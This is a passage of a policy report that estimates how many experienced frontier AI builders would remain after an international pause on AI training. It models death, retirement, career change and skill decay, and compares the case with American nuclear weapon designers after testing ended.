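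Builders might therefore leave faster than ordinary developers. Combining the bureau's effects for age, computing work and a master's degree gives an average transfer rate of about 6% a year for men of the model population's ages who otherwise resemble the woman in the example. This is twice the estimate for developers, partly because it relies on an older version of the bureau's model and on one unusual worker's other characteristics. A range of 3% to 6% a year seems reasonable.

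If the average transfer rate starts at 3% and falls with age as in the bureau's example, 77% of the model population would never have transferred after ten years, 64% after twenty and 56% after thirty, ignoring death and retirement. If it starts at 6%, the shares would be roughly 60%, 40% and 30%. If the rate stayed at 3% as people aged, only 40% would remain after thirty years. In the young variant, slightly fewer remain when the rate starts at 3% and falls with age, with 76% left after ten years and 54% after thirty.

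The bureau's definition of a transfer does not quite fit this question. The bureau would not count a builder who left a frontier laboratory to write payroll software, because both jobs are in the computing group, even though writing payroll software gives no practice at training models. It might count a researcher promoted to manage a training team, even though that person would still work on training models every day. Moves to other computing work would probably be much more common in a pause, so the number of people keeping up the relevant skills would fall faster than the number in computing.

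### When scientists stop publishing

*Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) tracked 142,776 scientists in 38 mostly rich countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years, about half within ten and about two-thirds within nineteen. These figures leave out anyone with only one paper, so the share of newcomers who stop early is probably higher.

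People are less likely to stop publishing once they are established. In the third year of their careers, about 8% of those still active stopped. Between the eleventh and fifteenth years, the rate was a little under 5% a year, though it rose to about 7% by the nineteenth. Scientists who started in 2010 left faster, with 58% gone after nine years, compared with 45% of the earlier group. Many frontier builders are new to the work, so a good number might have left within a decade even without a pause.

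But people who stop publishing may still be practising. Kwiek and Szymula themselves note that they may have moved into teaching, administration or a company job. The study uses publications because nobody has comparable employment records for the whole world.

American employment records show that publications can be a misleading measure of whether someone still works in AI. Akcigit and colleagues compared AI researchers who moved from a university to industry with others who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were writing about 65% fewer papers a year than if they had followed the comparison group's path, and their chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points. But they were producing over six times as many patents, and many were presumably working more closely with the largest models than ever before.

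Publication data exaggerate ordinary exit from AI research, perhaps greatly, because a builder who joined a secretive laboratory in 2023 and has published nothing since looks the same in the data as someone who left the field. During a pause, the data could instead understate exit. A former builder could publish commentary on AI policy every year without working on a training run, and publication records would show an unbroken career.

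Moves to industry are also less permanent than they look. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of AI researchers who left a university were still in industry within five years of leaving, which suggests that a sizeable minority had gone back. People can reverse a career change if their old field will take them back. These researchers had universities to return to, but a pause might leave people nowhere to practise for decades.

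### What happened when other fields closed

Ordinary exit rates are measured among people who could have stayed in their field. Russian science after 1991 shows what can happen when funding disappears. Official statistics put the number of researchers in Russia at about 804,000 in 1992, 519,000 in 1995 and 426,000 in 2000. The total fell by nearly 14% a year in the first three years and about 4% a year in the next five.

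Those are net losses, and newcomers replaced some of the people who left, so more left than the totals suggest. Some of them retired and others emigrated to do the same work elsewhere, which would count as a loss to Russia but not to the world. The figures also cover every science, and few disciplines closed. Still, the pattern is likely to hold in a pause. People who can easily find something better leave soon after the shock, and those who remain are older, more committed or short of alternatives.

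Small sums persuaded some Soviet scientists to stay in research. George Soros paid for emergency grants, typically $500 each, to more than 28,000 of them. In *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), Ina Ganguli compared scientists whose publication records had just qualified them for a grant with those who had just missed out. She found that, near the cut-off, the grants more than doubled publications and made scientists more likely to stay in research. But $500 bought a lot in Russia in 1993. Former OpenAI employees would have more lucrative alternatives, so keeping them in research would cost much more.

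The closest precedent for a legal ban is Japanese aviation. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the Allied occupation prohibited aircraft production and research, and the ban lasted until 1952. Some engineers moved to car companies and others to the national railways, where much of their engineering knowledge was still useful. Tadashi Matsudaira, who had worked on dangerous vibrations in naval aircraft, went on to study vibrations in trains, and his work contributed to the first Shinkansen bullet trains.

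Several of the leading wartime designers later returned to aircraft design. Jiro Horikoshi, who had designed the Zero fighter, helped with the early design of the YS-11, a passenger aircraft that first flew in 1962. This suggests that some experts can be brought back after a ban of about seven years, although famous designers are easier to find than ordinary engineers and more likely to be invited back. It is little evidence about a thirty-year ban, since Horikoshi, who was 42 in 1945, would have been 72 by the end of one.

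The Superconducting Super Collider, a giant American particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993, is a less useful comparison because particle physics continued at other laboratories, including CERN in Europe. About 2,000 people worked on the collider, and those who lost their jobs in Texas could, with luck, do similar work elsewhere. A pause limited to one country would resemble this case, since AI developers could keep in practice by moving abroad, but an enforced international pause would prevent that.

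### How the rules of a pause would change exit

A pause could allow small-scale machine learning, include funding for safety research, or ban nearly everything related to training AI. The table shows estimates of how many of 1,000 experienced builders would still be doing related work under each set of rules. The estimates are this report's own calculations and don't account for death or retirement.

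| Rules during the pause | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale machine learning allowed | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| Only safety research allowed, with 300 funded posts | 300 | 180 | 120 | 90 |
| All related work banned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row uses the higher transfer rate, which starts at 6% a year, because people can leave machine learning without leaving computing. It assumes that companies still want most of these people when the pause begins. That is plausible if companies can keep selling existing models and building small, specialized ones, as the MIRI draft would allow. If investors lost interest, the early losses could look more like Russia's, and a third of the builders might leave within three years even though their jobs were still legal.

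The 300 people left after thirty years would have kept up some of the skills the job needs. Training small models would keep them in practice at cleaning data, comparing designs and noticing when an evaluation is misleading, but not at dealing with the faults of a full-scale run.

The second row depends mainly on the assumption that 300 builders get funding. Doubling that number would double every figure in the row. The row also assumes that employers do not rehire former builders to replace those who leave. If they did, they could keep 300 builders at work for much longer, though fewer would want to return after years in another career.

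Pay would partly determine which jobs AI researchers moved to. Akcigit and colleagues put the earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers in American industry at $1.9 million a year in 2021, compared with $392,000 in universities (both in 2015 dollars). The best-paid builders would take a pay cut of about 80% to join a safety institute that paid university salaries. But frontier pay would probably collapse during a pause, so the institute would mainly be competing with other jobs they could do, such as quantitative trading.

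Safety research would preserve different skills than small-scale training would. Researchers who study how existing models behave would stay familiar with large networks and with evaluation. They might also train old models further, within whatever limit the rules set. They would get no practice at training a large model from scratch unless their funder made an exception.

A total ban would end all practice at once, but some builders could still be found. Indeed's Hiring Lab found that 69% of people who left one job for another moved to a different occupational category. Software development was among the five fields that people were least likely to leave, with a rate between those of nursing (28%) and accounting (about half). If builders who lost their jobs left the field at a similar rate, between 280 and 500 of the 1,000 would leave software straight away.

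If a third of them did, as a middle estimate, and the rest later changed occupations at the ordinary rate for developers, about 510 would still be in computing after ten years, 430 after twenty and 370 after thirty. A government that kept a list could approach these people first. They would know how to program and might have followed the field's history, but none of them would have trained a general AI model since the pause began.

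Most of the young people would leave first, whichever rules applied. They change occupation more readily, and someone with eighteen months' experience gives up less by leaving than someone with fifteen years'. In the short run this would protect the pool, because the most experienced people would be the least likely to leave. Later, the pool would depend on the people closest to retirement.

### How quickly unused skills fade

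A builder who left for another job would start forgetting at once. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, is the standard review of how skills fade. It combined 189 results from 53 studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising it and then took a test. It measured the loss as an effect size, d, which is the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another.

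The loss was close to zero within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice it had grown to d = −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then scored lower than about 92% of people had at the end of training. This doesn't mean they had lost 92% of their skill. Arthur and colleagues also found that people lost mental skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed. Training a model is mental work in which small errors are expensive, so on both counts it is one of the skills that fade faster.

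The average probably overstates what experienced builders would lose in a year. In many of the studies, people trained briefly on an unfamiliar task and then stopped practising. Someone who has spent six years training models has practised far beyond the point of first getting it right, which generally makes skills last longer. This applies less to the third of the workforce with under two years in the job.

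The best evidence on how knowledge fades over decades comes from ordinary schooling. In *Semantic Memory Content in Permastore* (1984), the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 733 people who had studied Spanish at school up to fifty years earlier. Their knowledge declined steeply for the first three to six years. What remained stayed roughly stable for up to about thirty years, even among people who had hardly used the language, and then declined again. People who had studied more Spanish remembered more throughout.

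If builders forget in the same way, they would lose most of their knowledge early in a pause, and someone who had been away for twenty years might remember nearly as much as someone away for six. But Bahrick tested vocabulary, grammar and reading, which are more like knowing how the parts of a network fit together than being able to diagnose a failing training run. Nobody seems to have measured how long that diagnostic ability lasts.

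Forgotten skills are also quicker to learn the second time. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of meaningless syllables, waiting, and timing how long it took to memorise them again. He needed about a third less time after a day and about a fifth less after a month, even though by then he could no longer recite most of the material. He tested only himself, and memorising syllables is very different from distributed computing, but later researchers have found similar savings many times.

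A test on the first day back would understate the skill of former frontier AI builders. With old code to read and a small model to practise on, they might relearn in months what would take a newcomer years. The number of months is a guess, and would depend on whether some colleagues had stayed in practice and could correct them.

A team can lose skills faster than its individual members forget them. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), C. Lanier Benkard studied how many hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 airliner. His estimates imply that the company kept only about 61% of its accumulated production experience from one year to the next. At that rate, a team would have about 8% left after five years. The factory lost and replaced workers as demand rose and fell, so this loss includes departures as well as forgetting. A ban that dispersed a laboratory's staff would cause both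 kinds of loss.

### Why old skills might stay useful

Skills can also lose value because the work changes, even if nobody forgets them. In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (2018), David Deming and Kadeem Noray found that the earnings advantage of degrees in subjects such as engineering and computer science started high but fell by more than half in the first ten years of working life. They attribute this to new technology, which makes old skills obsolete and leads employers to advertise for new ones. Graduates in these subjects also left technical occupations quickly.

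Deming and Noray measured how much more engineers earned than other graduates, and that gap can narrow because the other graduates catch up. The fall in returns therefore does not mean that engineers lose half their ability in a decade, but it does suggest that an engineer in a fast-moving field has to keep learning just to keep up.

Machine learning went through an extreme version of this after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network, won an important image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine-learning venues in the decade before. Those who stuck more closely to their earlier topics continued to publish more papers, but from 2013 onwards their work attracted fewer citations because the field had moved on to other topics, even though they had kept their skills.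 Scientists who had already been successful adapted more slowly.

A pause would remove much of the cause of this kind of obsolescence. If the ban on research worked, nobody would discover a better way to train a frontier model, and the methods of 2026 would still be the most advanced in 2046. A builder who returned after twenty years would face roughly the same problem she had left. Japan's aircraft engineers, by contrast, had to catch up after their ban because other countries had developed jet airliners in the meantime.

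Some skills would still become outdated during a pause. Programming languages and operating systems would keep changing because the rest of the economy uses them, and old training code would stop running unless someone maintained it. If small-scale machine learning were legal, people would probably find better methods for small models, and some of those methods would work on large ones. If a country secretly violated the pause, it would move ahead, and builders elsewhere would fall out of date without knowing it.

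A stricter ban would therefore cause builders to forget more, because they would get less practice, but what they still remembered would be more relevant. In normal times, someone who leaves AI research for ten years has to relearn what she forgot and also learn ten years of new methods. After a strict pause, she would only have to relearn what she forgot.

This holds only if the aim after the pause is to train the same kind of model. People might conclude that a safe AI requires a different design. A veteran of 2026 would still know a great deal about running large computations and spotting faults. But if veterans resemble the scientists Bao and colleagues studied, the most successful ones could be the slowest to give up their old methods.

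## How many would be left after ten to fifty years, and how few would be enough

Death, retirement and career change act on the same 1,000 people, so their effects multiply. A builder is available after a pause only if she is alive, has not retired and still does related work. Nobody has measured how many builders would meet all three conditions, so the counts below are also estimates.

### One formula for death, retirement and career change

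The number of builders still available after t years is

A(t) = Σ n(a) · S(a, t) · R(a + t) · e^(−ct)

The sum runs over the five starting ages. There are n(a) builders aged a when the pause begins, and S(a, t) is the share of them still alive t years later, taken from the life table by Arias and colleagues. R is 1 below retirement age and 0 from that age on. The last term is the share who have not changed occupation, where c is the transfer rate and e is about 2.718. A constant c means the same fraction of the remaining group leaves each year.

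Of the 300 builders who are 32 when the pause begins, 95.1% are alive twenty years later. They are 52, so none has reached 65 and R is 1. If c is 5%, e^(−1), or 36.8%, have not changed occupation. That leaves 300 × 0.951 × 0.368, or about 105 people.

The transfer rate, c, must exclude retirement because R already accounts for it. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' example, a man's yearly chance of leaving the labour force is 0.3% in his late thirties, 4.9% in his early sixties and 7.7% in his late sixties. Most of those exits are retirements, so counting them in c as well would remove the same people twice. With c at 6.4%, the transfer rate for all occupations, about 59 of the 1,000 would still be available after thirty years. Adding the 4.7% who leave the labour force would raise c to 11.1% and leave fewer than 15.

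Leaving exits out of c causes a smaller error. Some people stop work before 65 because of illness or to look after children, and the formula doesn't count these exits. For the man in the bureau's example, the chance of leaving this way is below 1% a year until his mid-fifties. For a woman in her late twenties it is 2%, though many such women later return.

The table assumes retirement at 65 and a transfer rate of 5%, near the top of the 3% to 6% range that the figures for computing workers suggest.

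| Length of pause | Alive | Alive and under 65 | Alive, under 65 and still in related technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 972 | 880 | 534 |
| 20 years | 919 | 710 | 261 |
| 30 years | 817 | 405 | 90 |
| 40 years | 640 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 years | 394 | 0 | 0 |

If nobody died, the last column would read 546, 276, 100, 0 and 0. Deaths therefore lower the thirty-year count by only about ten people, while career changes lower it by more than 300. Using the lower death rates of high earners would add about three people.

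(Arias and colleagues' table ends at 100, and the oldest builders would be 105 after fifty years. The Social Security Administration's table goes further, and at its rates probably none of the 100 who started at 55 would still be alive.)

The zeros at forty years come from the fixed retirement age, which also cuts the last column from about 176 to 102 in year 28 alone.

The last column describes a pause that allows small-scale machine learning. Under a total ban, a government would have to recruit from the people in the second-to-last column. There would be plenty of them for two decades, but they would all be out of practice.

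### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others as before. The table counts builders who are alive, below retirement age and still in related work.

| Change | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 534 | 261 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer rate of 2% | 720 | 476 | 222 | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer rate of 10% | 324 | 96 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
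| Retirement at 70 | 589 | 310 | 147 | 17 | 0 |
| Young variant | 583 | 315 | 141 | 0 | 0 |

For pauses of up to thirty years, the transfer rate has the largest effect on how many people are left. Raising it from 2% to 10% cuts the thirty-year count by a factor of eleven, while neither later retirement nor a younger workforce even doubles it. The transfer rate is also the least certain input. Demographers can predict how many 57-year-olds will die next year, but how many former AI builders would still be working in machine learning in 2056 depends on what the treaty allows and whether anyone wants to pay them.

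The starting ages are nearly as uncertain, but they matter less. The young variant has 700 people aged 27 or 32, compared with 450 in the model population, and only people who start that young are still under 65 after thirty years.

If people retire at 65, nobody is left after forty years, however low the transfer rate. The most favourable assumptions combined (the young variant, retirement at 70 and a transfer rate of 2%) leave about 131 people after forty years and nobody after fifty, so a fifty-year pause would end with no working builders under any of these assumptions. Some former builders in their late seventies might be able to answer questions.

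### Why one average rate removes too many people

A single transfer rate treats every builder as equally likely to leave, but some would look for any job that let them keep training models, and others would be glad of a reason to do something else. Suppose half leave at 2% a year and half at 8%, so that the average rate starts at 5%. After thirty years, 55% of the first half and 9% of the second half remain, which is 32% of the whole group. If everyone left at 5% a year, 22% would remain.

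The difference arises because the people with the high leaving rate mostly go early, and the average rate among those who remain then falls. By year 30, about 86% of those remaining come from the half with the low rate, and the group as a whole is leaving at under 3% a year. The function e^(−ct) is convex in c, so its average over several different rates is always higher than its value at the average rate. After deaths and retirement, the model population has about 130 people left at 30 years with mixed rates, compared with 90 if everyone leaves at the average rate. At 10 years the gap is small, with 558 people left compared with 534.

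Ageing has a similar effect. If the average rate at which builders leave starts at 5%, and each person's rate then falls with age as in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' example, about 564 remain after ten years, 314 after twenty and 125 after thirty.

The pause itself might also make loss rates start high and then fall, as they did in Russia when science funding collapsed. A loss of 14% a year for three years followed by 4% a year would leave about 420 builders after ten years, far fewer than 534. After thirty years it would leave about 86, almost the same as a steady 5%. The Russian figures include some retirement, so these estimates slightly overstate the losses. But heavy early losses evidently matter much more for a restart after ten years than for one after thirty.

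The main estimate of 90 people is therefore probably too low, if 5% is the right average. A number between 90 and 130 seems more likely.

### Discounting for lost skills

Someone who trains only small models for twenty years will lose some of her skill at building frontier models. We can roughly account for this by counting each remaining builder as a fraction of a fully practised one. Nobody has measured the right fractions, so we guess one half for a builder who stayed in related work and one fifth for a builder under 65 who left it. The fractions can stay the same throughout the pause if memory for this work resembles memory for school Spanish, which fades in the first few years and then holds steady for decades.

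On this guess, the 880 people alive and under 65 after ten years would be equivalent to about 336 practised builders. That number falls to 220 after twenty years and 108 after thirty.

People who left the field account for more than half of the thirty-year figure, because there are about 315 of them and only 90 who stayed. Even if each counts for a tenth rather than a fifth, they supply about two-fifths of the total. A government that wanted to restart AI development would therefore need to approach them as well as people still working in machine learning. To find them, it would need old staff lists and current addresses, which are easily lost even though keeping them costs little.

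Adding up fractions of people can overstate how much skill is left, because two people with half the skill can replace one expert only if they remember different halves. They would probably remember much the same half, because working on small models would have given them all the same practice. Even a hundred such people could all be stuck on the same fault in a full-scale run.

Because people relearn quickly, discounting the headcount for lost skills matters most when a government is in a hurry. If a restart can take three years, with the first spent on training runs of increasing size, the undiscounted headcount becomes a better guide to what the group could do.

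### How many people it takes to train a model

A restart team is the smallest group with the skills to train a model at the level reached before the pause. Nobody knows its size, because no laboratory has tried to train a frontier model with as few people as possible. Contributor lists show how many people took part in a project, which may be more or fewer than the project needed.

Some author lists are short. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 authors for a coding model, with eight named as core contributors and another six under leadership and senior advice. The bibliography of *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists at least 45 authors for Olmo 3, a general model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first 30 are in alphabetical order by first name, and then the alphabet starts again, which suggests a core group of 30 with others helping.

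These models were not at the frontier when they came out, so they may have needed fewer people than a frontier model would. Inflection, a startup with about 70 employees in 2023, is better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that training Inflection-2, the startup's model from that year, took 10^25 operations, which is about half of its estimate for GPT-4 and ten times the MIRI draft's limit on training runs. The Chinese laboratories that credited fewer than 200 people each are not far behind the frontier either. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones.

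Large companies' lists are much longer. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of open models from Google, names 88 contributors in just the part of its alphabetical list from Aagnes to Hauth. They include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and presumably did not debug the models himself. *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers* describes another Google paper and notes that lists this long blur the difference between core contributors and everyone else. Some shorter lists have the same problem. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists its authors alphabetically by first name, so an outsider cannot tell whose absence would have stopped the project.

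A restart might need fewer people than these lists suggest, for two reasons. First, much of a laboratory's effort goes into finding better methods, and Epoch AI reports that final training runs account for a minority of what companies spend on computation for research and development. A restart team would be trying to regain a known level of capability, so it could skip most of that search if the old methods survived in writing. Second, the team might have computing power to spare. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs on the scale of GPT-4 each month. If machines like that were available, a team could get through several failed runs that would have ruined a startup in 2023.

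Other evidence suggests that the lists leave out people who mattered. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports training a model on 45 trillion tokens "with no instability", but the team had a lot of help. Outside partners and DeepSeek's own employees used the model in their daily work and reported its failures. Subject experts helped define good training data. The team also used other researchers' published optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) and judged images with a model from Hugging Face. A restart team would have to replace much of this help or do the work itself. It would also lack the recent practice that made a smooth run possible.

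With good records and plenty of computing power, a team of 50 seems about the smallest that could work, though 200, roughly the size of a Chinese laboratory's author list, is a safer assumption. Newcomers with no experience from before the pause could fill some of the posts, especially if they had a recipe as complete as the one *K2-Horizon* (2026) provides for its six open models.

### Keeping someone in every specialism

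Two hundred remaining experts would not be enough if they all knew the same things. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes work that includes preparing text, preparing images, designing the network, choosing the training settings, building the part that processes images, testing the result, creating tasks for post-training, and storing intermediate results so that the finished model is cheap to run. Splitting the calculation across thousands of chips and keeping those chips running are two more skills. That makes about ten specialisms, and losing any of them could hold up the rest.

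Suppose there are k specialisms with m people in each, and each person is still available with probability p. A specialism loses everyone with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance that all of them keep at least one person is

(1 − (1 − p)^m)^k

Suppose each person has a 10% chance of remaining (p = 0.1), about the share left after thirty years in the main estimate. With ten specialisms of 20 people each, any one specialism has an 88% chance of keeping at least one person, but the chance that all ten do is only 27%. On average 20 of the original 200 people would remain, but usually at least one specialism would be empty. With 50 people in each specialism, the chance that all ten keep someone rises to 95%.

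The next table repeats the calculation with ten equal specialisms and the survival shares from the main estimate. The smallest pool matches David Luan's figure.

| Size of pool at the start | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 35 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | almost 100% | 90% | 6% | almost 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.9% | 36% | 0% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0% |

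A thirty-year pause would almost certainly leave a gap in expertise if frontier AI depends on 150 people, but if it depends on several thousand, gaps are very unlikely until the whole pool has retired.

These results assume that each person stays or leaves independently and that everyone has the same chance of staying. Neither assumption is realistic. Colleagues often leave together, and a bank that hired one expert in splitting calculations across chips might well want the rest of the team. Some skills are also more in demand outside AI than others. If each person's probability of staying is 0.15 in five of the ten specialisms and 0.05 in the other five, the average is still 0.1, but with 50 people in each specialism, the chance that all ten still have at least one person falls from 95% to 67%.

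Keeping every specialism covered is harder when they differ in size. If one has five people and the other nine have 55 each, the total is still 500, but the chance of keeping them all covered is only 40%. A laboratory's most fragile skill is probably the one that only two or three people have, because nobody else has needed to learn it.

But specialisms may be less separate than in this calculation. If the work divides into five broad fields instead of ten narrow ones, the same 200 people make five groups of 40, and the chance of keeping someone in each rises from 27% to 93%. Small laboratories probably do better, since a team of 38 is hardly big enough for people who know only one thing. Cross-training before a pause might therefore preserve more expertise than hiring would.

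One survivor per specialism is also a very low standard. That person might refuse to come back or have forgotten the details, and would have nobody to check their work. Requiring at least three survivors per specialism changes little for a pool of 1,000, which would still have about a 95% chance of meeting that standard after thirty years.

A government that planned ahead could choose three people in each of the ten specialisms and pay them to stay in practice, as far as the rules allowed, replacing anyone who left or retired. These thirty people would preserve the range of skills better than several hundred random survivors, though a restart team would need more people. The hard part is knowing which specialisms matter, and the laboratories can list them better now than a ministry could thirty years later.

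### How long a pause would have to last

A pause would halve the pool in the same time whatever its size. Half of the builders would be dead after about 46 years, and half would be dead or over 65 by year 28. With a transfer rate of 5%, half would have left related work, retired or died after about 11 years. But a restart depends on how many people remain, and half of a large pool can be far more than it needs.

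A pool of 1,000 could represent the most capable people at the frontier laboratories, and 10,000 is the upper end of the estimate for experienced builders worldwide. A pool of 50,000 includes machine-learning researchers who have never trained a frontier model. That is somewhat more than the 42,000 AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues traced in American records.

| Size of pool | Alive after 30 years | Alive and under 65 after 30 years | Still in related work after 10 years | Still in related work after 20 years | Still in related work after 30 years |
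|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 817 | 405 | 534 | 261 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 8,200 | 4,100 | 5,300 | 2,600 | 900 |
| 50,000 | 41,000 | 20,000 | 27,000 | 13,000 | 4,500 |

The threshold is the first year in which fewer than 200 people remain, the more cautious estimate of a restart team.

| Size of pool | Alive | Alive and under 65 | Still in related work, 5% transfer rate | Still in related work, 10% transfer rate |
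|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | after year 50 | year 33 | year 25 | year 15 |
| 10,000 | after year 50 | year 38 | year 38 | year 31 |
| 50,000 | after year 50 | year 38 | year 38 | year 36 |

After a ten-year pause, each of these pools would still have at least 200 people, the threshold used here. The pause would disrupt the field and leave many people out of practice, but a government could still assemble a team of experienced builders fairly easily. A twenty-year pause would bring the pool of 1,000 below the threshold only if about 10% of people left each year. A thirty-year pause would also do so at 5%. The two larger pools would not fall below the threshold until the fourth decade.

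The bigger pools differ so little because the fixed retirement age removes everyone by year 38, however many there were at the start. This makes the threshold look sharper than it would be. With the gradual retirement rates from Chang and colleagues' survey and a transfer rate of 5%, about 230 of the pool of 10,000 would still be in related work after forty years, and more than 1,100 of the pool of 50,000. Forty years is therefore a fair estimate of the threshold for a pool of 10,000. For a pool of 50,000 it would come some time in the fifth decade, though few of those people had frontier experience to begin with.

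The pool would become too small sooner if builders lost skills during the pause. If two out-of-practice builders can do the work of one practised builder, a restart needs 400 people instead of 200, and the pool of 1,000 falls below that in year 16 instead of year 25. But if only 50 people are needed, the pool of 1,000 lasts until year 33.

Individual countries would reach the threshold before the world did. If the world had 10,000 experienced builders and one country had 1,000 of them, that country could fall below 200 in year 25 while more than a thousand remained elsewhere. It could recruit abroad if other governments let it.

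By the same estimates, attrition would probably be slow to stop an illegal project. Of a pool of 10,000, about 900 people would still be in related work after thirty years. If one in twenty of them were willing to break the law for enough money, a rogue government could hire 45 experienced builders, more than the 38 people who produced IQuest-Coder-V1. Unlike a legitimate restart, it could also begin recruiting in the first year of the pause, when nearly all 10,000 were still available.

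## What happened to nuclear weapon designers after testing stopped

The number of AI builders left after a pause depends heavily on how many change jobs, which nobody can observe in advance. American nuclear weapons design is a real case for comparison. The United States has not carried out a full-scale nuclear test since 1992 or fielded a newly designed weapon since 1991, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design the country's warheads. The government kept paying the designers but stopped the full-scale tests through which they had learned and proved their skill. The MIRI draft would restrict AI builders in a similar way, since they could still train small models but not large ones.

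### How many designers had tested a weapon

There were never many nuclear weapon designers. In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports two insiders' estimates for the late 1980s. One thought the country had about fifty good designers, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, and the other thought it had about seventy.

The designers were also getting old. Congress set up the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) to find out how the laboratories could keep enough skilled people without testing. It found that more than 60% of the designers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the other design laboratory, were between 50 and 65. By 2000, about fifty Americans knew how to make real tests work and remembered doing it. Half of the Los Alamos designers with that experience were in their mid-fifties and likely to retire within four years.

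In 2008 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, warned that half of the laboratories' scientists were over 50 and many of the younger ones had little or no experience designing a weapon. Nobody seems to have published a count of test-experienced designers for the 2020s, but the number must be very small. The youngest people in the commission's 50-to-65 group would now be about 77, and even someone who took part in the last tests at 28 would be 62.

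We can roughly compare these counts with the survivor formula. Deaths would have removed about 3% of the designers between 1992 and 2000. If the number of designers fell from 70 to 50 over that period, just under 4% left each year for other reasons, including retirement. If there were 60 in 1992, about 2% did. The formula's 5% annual transfer rate would have left about 45 of the 70 even if nobody had retired. So the designers seem to have stayed somewhat longer than the formula predicts, although the estimates came from different people, who may have defined "designer" differently.

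By the formula, about 25 of every 1,000 people in the model population remain after 34 years. At that rate, about two of the 70 designers would remain, or five if they retired at age 70. The true number is probably no higher, because the designers were older than the model population when testing stopped. Steady pay may have kept people in their jobs for the first decade, but nearly all of them have since left because of age.

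### The years when almost nobody was hired

The laboratories made the ageing problem worse by hiring very few people. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers for weapons work, while more than 400 left. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which makes weapon components, hired 60 people for the programme and lost more than 1,200. The commission explained that when the workload shrank after the Cold War, managers did what most businesses would do: they cut recruitment and offered older workers incentives to retire early. By the late 1990s, 34% of the weapons workforce was over 50, compared with just over 20% of scientists and engineers nationally.

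Restarting hiring was hard. After years without recruiters on campus, many engineering students no longer knew that the laboratories existed, and those who did often thought the laboratories offered little interesting design work. Staff doubted that the government was committed to the work or that their own sites would stay open. The commission worried that this made weapons work look like a "sunset industry". A pause would probably give AI training an even worse reputation, because students would be preparing for an illegal job.

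The survivor formula doesn't capture this problem because it includes only people who were in the field when the pause began. If a field hires nobody in the first five years of a pause, it will have few people in their mid-forties twenty years later, when it needs them to teach.

### What the government did to slow the loss

The main remedy was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which planners expected to cost about $4.5 billion a year for ten years. It replaced explosive tests with computer simulation, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and closer inspection of ageing weapons. The program also gave designers difficult work. The American Institute of Physics quotes Los Alamos director Thom Mason calling the experimental facilities "absolutely essential" to the laboratory's assessments today. He added that planners had conceived them at the end of the Cold War, so this way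 of preserving skill took decades of preparation.

New designers learned mainly from older ones. According to the commission, people in the field widely agreed that a designer needed at least five years alongside senior colleagues before working independently. In 1996 Los Alamos added a course called TITANS, which taught new staff design and how to use old data. Sandia, a third weapons laboratory, began a two-year programme in 1998 with twelve people. Staff also organised archives and recorded interviews with retiring colleagues. Los Alamos still treats this work as unfinished, and a 2026 issue of its magazine lists "new approaches" to preserving and passing on knowledge (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

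Money could not produce more experienced staff to train new hires, and the commission feared that too few would have time to do it once hiring picked up. The dates support this concern. If half of the experienced designers at Los Alamos were going to retire within four years of 2000, and training took at least five, many apprentices who started that year would have lost their teachers before they finished.

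The commission also found no systematic plan for recalling skilled people who had left, even those who had only moved to another job at the same site. It proposed a small reserve, modelled on the military reserves, whose members would be paid to stay available and train regularly. A similar reserve could suit an AI pause. The MIRI draft already suggests paying some former researchers to do peaceful work, and the same payments could keep them in practice if the rules allowed it.

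### Designers who never saw a test

Nuclear tests had been a way to judge designers as well as weapons. Air Force Magazine (2000) describes them as the designers' "audition" and quotes one veteran saying that careers were "made and broken" at the Nevada test site. The commission said that without tests, the laboratories needed new ways to judge whether a designer was competent. Los Alamos and Livermore, long-standing rivals, came to depend on each other to check their work.

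During an earlier voluntary halt in US testing, from 1958 to 1961, people came to trust their computer models more, veterans told MacKenzie. As one put it, "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left." After testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated some effects of ageing on their weapons. Computer models have improved enormously since then, so the same mistake is unlikely, but it is troubling that confidence rose during the halt, when nobody could check the models against new tests.

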